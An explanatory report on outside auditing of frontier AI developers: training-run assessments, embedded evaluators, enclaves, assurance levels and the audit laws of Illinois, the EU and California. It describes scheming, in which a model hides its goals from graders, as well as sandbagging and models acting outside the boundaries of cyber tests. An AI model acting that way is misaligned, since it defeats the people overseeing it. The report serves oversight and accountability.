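
These terms were still better than those of two months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication.

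### Assessing a model while it trains

A few weeks before the investigation, Apollo Research argued in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders should examine the later stages of a model's training as well as the finished model, to study how such behaviour develops.

Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Suppose that, halfway through training, a model reasons openly about pleasing the grader so that training won't change its goals. The developer notices and adds training examples of better-looking reasoning. By the end, the model may have lost the goal, or it may only have stopped writing about it. The finished model could pass a test in both cases, but a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from before the examples were added would still show the original reasoning.

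Apollo proposes three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it could reveal | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Replies and full reasoning from copies saved during training | A tendency that appears and later disappears from view | Rivals could train an imitation on the reasoning if they got enough of it |
| Data inspections | Example replies, training tasks, scoring methods and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the tendency, and whether the cause was one bad dataset or many tasks | Details of its training methods |
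| Process reviews | A log of problems the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether the developer trained away the symptoms | Less, since it can redact the log |

For checkpoint tests, the developer could run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests itself and return the replies. Apollo Research thinks companies could start doing this now. Letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly would be more useful because the evaluator could follow up on odd replies.

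Data inspections expose more proprietary information, so Apollo suggests starting small. The company and the evaluators could find two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and the company could share only the training data used between them. They could also practise on an old training run, whose secrets matter less.

Process reviews address a problem that builds up as a developer repeatedly corrects a model's bad behaviour. Each correction may fix the cause or only hide the symptom. If each had a 10% chance of only hiding the symptom, independently of the others, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 corrections had done so. Together, the corrections could amount to training the model to pass inspection, even though each decision might look reasonable by itself.

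Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen it emerge in the wild. No agreed standard exists for how much corrective training is too much. Apollo also plans to carry out checkpoint assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. The case for them still holds if scheming is rare, because they can run alongside training without delaying a release.

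### What became of the September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

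Negotiations over publication were harder. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources cited in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but that it did not seek approval over whole reports.

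On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

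For a separate review published in November, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. An auditor who could only query released models could not have checked the risk report's account of that acceleration.

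Readers can't check METR's estimate either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, but without that evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgment for one of the most important facts about the company.

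OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The commentator thezvi collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Host | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to architecture or customer data |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
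| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run at first |
| OpenAI | Transluce, an evaluation group | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
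| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies model internals | Training problems visible inside the model | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was one of the main purposes of the original proposal.

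The agreements reach further into training than the August investigation did. Apollo will see selected checkpoints, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training, which covers all three tiers of its July proposal. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and the model's attempts at training tasks. The evaluators could use this access to answer some of the questions the August agreement excluded, though not necessarily about the models in that incident.

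Staff interviews may be less productive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators.

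Money could also affect evaluators' independence. Anthropic will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

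### Government testers

The UK and US government institutes have had deep access for longer, though mostly for testing models and safeguards. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It worked with its US counterpart, CAISI, to find weaknesses that the companies could fix. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and several private groups. It also said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was about to launch.

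Government testers have advantages over a small non-profit because they can work with classified information and don't need to raise donations or win contracts from the companies. But developers give them access voluntarily, and that access can easily lapse when no law requires developers to admit auditors. For example, Anthropic decided not to give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

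### People compared with protected machines

On-site work suits questions that nobody can write down in advance. At OpenAI, the investigators learned what was missing from their data only by studying it, and then asked for more.

Enclaves and proofs are better than on-site evaluators for a fixed test that an auditor wants to repeat. Running 500 questions on every new version of a model needs no judgment once the test exists, and outsiders can check a signed score or a proof without trusting the auditor's account. A developer could also let on-site evaluators choose what to measure, then use an enclave to repeat the measurement after they leave.

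Evaluators are also scarce. METR's team of six at Anthropic has about 240 hours in a working week. The blue team in the 2025 auditing game spent the same amount of time on five models and still misjudged one of the two sandbaggers. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established process.

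That is a good reason not to treat six people's silence on a subject as reassurance. It is a weaker reason to doubt what they do report, since a small team can still find a serious problem in the part of the company it examines.

### Securing the evaluators

Evaluators who know a developer's secrets become targets for anyone who wants those secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a new training method. Limiting what leaves the developer's machines can protect bulk data, but it can't stop an evaluator from remembering a short secret, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect those.

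The companies have discussed assigning employees to watch evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. An observer might prevent a leak, but employees would probably be less candid in front of a colleague. METR has asked for private interviews. A ban on working for two developers at once would be easier to justify, but there are so few qualified evaluators that it would leave some companies with nobody suitable.

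The models under test are also a risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some of these tests deliberately use models with lowered safeguards, so evaluators need strong isolation on their own systems as well as good password habits. Government testers face the same problem, and the UK institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing.

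An evaluator that works on the developer's premises avoids holding much of this material, but it loses its access if the relationship breaks down.

### An AI reader inside an enclave

One proposal would have an AI model in a secure enclave do some of the reading that people would otherwise do. The developer and the auditor first sign a plan that specifies the data, the questions for the model and exactly what the enclave may release. The developer then sends its records to the enclave, the model reads them, and the auditor receives only the agreed answer, perhaps a single yes or no each week.

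An auditor might want to know whether a developer is training a model on its own reasoning text, which could teach it to hide bad intentions. Apollo has suggested that the developer run the auditor's grading instructions on its training data and report the scores. This is simpler than running them in an enclave, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to run them honestly.

The auditor would still need to know that the enclave was receiving all the relevant records, because a developer could submit data from one training run and do something else in another. Someone would therefore have to visit from time to time to check that the enclave was still connected to the real training system and to look for new questions to ask.

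The developer could also try to fool the model acting as reader. That model would be open, because both sides need to be able to inspect it, so the developer could practise on its own copy until it found text that reliably produced the answer it wanted. Choosing the reader at random from several models just before each run would make this harder.

Even an honest reader makes mistakes. If it scans 100,000 training examples for forbidden material and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will flag about 100 innocent examples every time, so asking whether it found anything is useless. The auditor could ask whether it flagged more than 150, which would rarely happen by chance, but the developer could then include about 40 forbidden examples and usually stay under the limit. The proposal lets the developer appeal a flag by submitting further evidence to the enclave. This would let the auditor set a lower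 limit but would lead to more disputes.

A working prototype exists on Tinfoil's enclave service, but it is only a demonstration in which anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. Given the published attacks on enclaves, a real version would also need a neutral host, so the developer would have to send its training records to that host's machine.

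## How much access audit laws and assurance levels call for

The investigators who read 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI learned far more than an auditor could by sending prompts to Gemini, but that doesn't establish how much access is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI's Miles Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, proposes a scale that grades an audit by how wrong its conclusion could still be, and sets out the time and access each grade needs. The laws are vaguer. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but it entitles the auditor only to "reasonably necessary" materials.

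### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Replies from several versions of the model, with reasoning text, word probabilities and the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents | Runs private tests, tries to get past safeguards, interviews key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
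| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, some training data, computing and decision records | Repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging, interviews staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, all training data, internal messages about safety | Reviews major decisions as they happen and monitors models and computing automatically | Several million dollars a year |
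| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams look for deliberate deception, even taking sample chips apart | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. A level 1 auditor mostly accepts the company's word. It can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but would probably miss an ability that only skilled elicitation reveals, or a model the company didn't mention. A level 2 auditor relies on evidence it gathered itself and can catch sloppy practice or cherry-picked results, but it still assumes nobody is actively deceiving it.

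Level 3 should catch most deliberate concealment. Level 4 is for audits where the auditor expects a rich and determined developer to cheat, such as one checking whether American and Chinese companies were following a safety agreement between their governments.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 it called level 1 the peak of current practice, because most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have and tested each model once. Even level 1 audits were new, and the paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

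### Why levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet

At the higher assurance levels, an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing from the evidence. That is hard because a small act, such as an employee carrying the weights out on a USB stick, can matter a great deal.

Accounting for all of a company's computing is a partial remedy. Suppose a company runs 100,000 GPUs and its records explain 97% of their use over 30 days. The unexplained 3% is equivalent to 3,000 GPUs running all month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 3% of the 10²⁶ that Illinois uses to define a frontier model, so the company couldn't have secretly trained a new one in that month, but it could easily have fine-tuned an existing model to remove its refusals. A level 3 auditor could use these records to rule out a major hidden training run, but a level 4 auditor,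 who also has to rule out small ones, would need almost perfect records.

The records that would settle such questions are often the ones a developer most wants to keep secret, a problem arms inspectors also face. A developer could vet auditors thoroughly and show each one only part of the material, or use cryptography to prove facts about its records without revealing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists confidential tests of large models and proofs of training among the methods that still need research. The Gemini pilot and FlashProve have since made progress, but neither has yet been used on one of the largest closed models.

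Findings also go out of date, so both levels require constant monitoring. This can be done by embedded evaluators or with a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A data centre could use one to report that it was still running only the audited model, without giving outsiders a way in.

The paper's estimates are early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4. Both are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon. The level 4 date looks optimistic because that level relies partly on hardware attestation, and researchers have since forged attestations on current Intel servers with cheap parts.

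### Where the main cases fall

| Case | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots | Outside the scale | The researchers studied recommendation logs, not a general-purpose model |
| 2024 enclave test with GPT-2 | None | The model and the questions were public |
| AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Below 1 | AVERI saw replies from one version of one model |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | 1, with some level 2 evidence | They had logs and interviews, but only six days and one incident to study |
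| METR's review of the pace of Anthropic's work | 2, on one question | It spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | 2, if the access lasts | It can use internal systems but can't see the models' architecture |
| Apollo's project at OpenAI | 2, on one risk | It will see selected checkpoints and training data over four months |

These placements are rough, because a case can match a level on access but fall short on time or breadth. They suggest that *Frontier AI Auditing* was only slightly early in expecting level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. Level 2 also calls for the auditor to confirm that customers receive the audited model, which no published audit of a closed model appears to have done yet.

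The Gemini pilot ranks lowest in the table for assurance, although it had the strongest privacy protection of any test of a closed model. An enclave can hide the questions and the weights, but the assurance level depends on what the auditor can find out. Google could have raised the level by running several versions of the model in the same enclave, including one without refusals, and by letting AVERI interview staff.

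### What Illinois gives an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an outside auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

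The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the developer writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass its audit.

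The access clause covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. It doesn't mention querying a model, reading its internals or fine-tuning it. If an auditor wanted to fine-tune a model to check a claim that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the auditor could argue that the test is necessary. The developer could reply that its own test records are enough, and the act provides no procedure for settling the dispute.

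The developer may impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Lawmakers clarified the rules on proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Restrictions on copying and removing materials would suit an auditor reading policy documents, but they could severely hamper an investigation like METR's at OpenAI, which depended on AI agents to process the transcripts.

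The act also gives the auditor less protection than it gives the developer. No clause stops the developer from reading the auditor's test questions or training on them, though the act does exempt the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and having the auditor attest that the public summary is fair, none of which Illinois requires.

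Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The largest fine for a first skipped audit is therefore about what *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates a level 2 audit will cost. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

### The European Union and California

The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to have their models evaluated by independent outsiders, as long as they can find qualified ones, and covers models already on the market as well as new ones. According to MINT Research, AVERI describes the duty as giving evaluators adequate access, information and time. "Adequate" is as open to dispute as "reasonably necessary" is in Illinois. Signing is voluntary, though it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese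 developers had not signed.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. The Commission could therefore overcome a developer's refusal that would stop a private auditor. But the power is meant for investigating particular cases and doesn't provide for regular audits of every model.

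California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January, creates a voluntary scheme of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A 2025 version of the bill would also have let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

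Together these laws could help a buyer or a regulator tell a serious auditor from a poor one. But the assessments are voluntary, so an auditor would still have only the access the developer agreed to give.

The access clauses in Illinois and the AI Act don't mention enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs or any other privacy technology. The reading room is the closest Illinois comes to one. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI sees this as a general pattern, with rules calling for security and privacy in audits but offering little on how to achieve them.

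Lawmakers have a good reason not to specify a technology. A law passed in July that required attestation from an Intel enclave would have looked dated by September, when researchers published DDRop. Lawmakers could instead have required a result, such as the developer being unable to read or keep an auditor's private questions. The auditor and the developer could then choose an enclave, a neutral host or a guarded room, depending on how valuable the questions were.

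### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term. The term presumably covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers the free model use that AVERI accepts from several developers, or a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic.

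An auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client that may hire it again. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Some professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%. It might struggle to find that many, especially if developers barred whole organisations from working for their rivals.

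*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a different source of funding at level 3. It suggests several but doesn't choose among them, because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one.

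For catastrophic risks, it seems better to fund audits through a levy on developers and have a regulator assign the auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the act, so it would have a way to collect the levy. This would follow Brundage's suggestion that developers pay for audits but don't select the auditor. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and a government could also pressure the auditors it appoints.

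Auditors are also in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of assessment. Illinois requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm might be able to meet the experience requirement by having hired such an expert. That could bring in badly needed staff, or produce audits that check paperwork and hardly examine the models.

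### Narrow tests presented as full audits

A private test can be accurate and still mislead people about the company that passed it. If AVERI had published a good score for Flash-Lite, the score would have shown nothing about Google's stronger models, how Flash-Lite behaves when software splits a harmful task across many chats, or how well Google protects its weights from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls such mistaken inferences "abstraction errors" and recommends examining the whole company to avoid them.

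Descriptions of a review can change without anyone intending to deceive. Google and AVERI announced the Gemini pilot as an evaluation, but MINT Research's account also calls it a "double-blind audit". Accountants call this effect the expectations gap, because the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. In Illinois, readers could easily mistake a finding that a developer "substantially complied" for a finding that its models are safe.

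Privacy technology may add to the confusion, because a signed score or a mathematical proof looks more authoritative than an evaluator's opinion even when it covers only one test. Developers also have a reason to prefer fixed tests, since open-ended questions about logs and training could uncover something they didn't expect.

The main defense of limited tests is that they are still better than a company's assessment of itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues this for level 1, but concedes that such work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Its sample conclusion for level 1 states that the evaluators had three weeks and ordinary interface access, and found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. These details show readers how little the auditors ruled out.

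The reply is convincing if auditors report the test's limits with its result and don't use the test in place of a deeper one. The paper recommends that auditors state the assurance level, what they left out and why, including any access the company refused. It also recommends that they count a refusal without good reason against the company, as financial auditors do.

Illinois requires the auditor to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, which discloses some of the audit's limits. But the developer writes the summary that most people will read, and no rule requires the developer to mention those limits in it.
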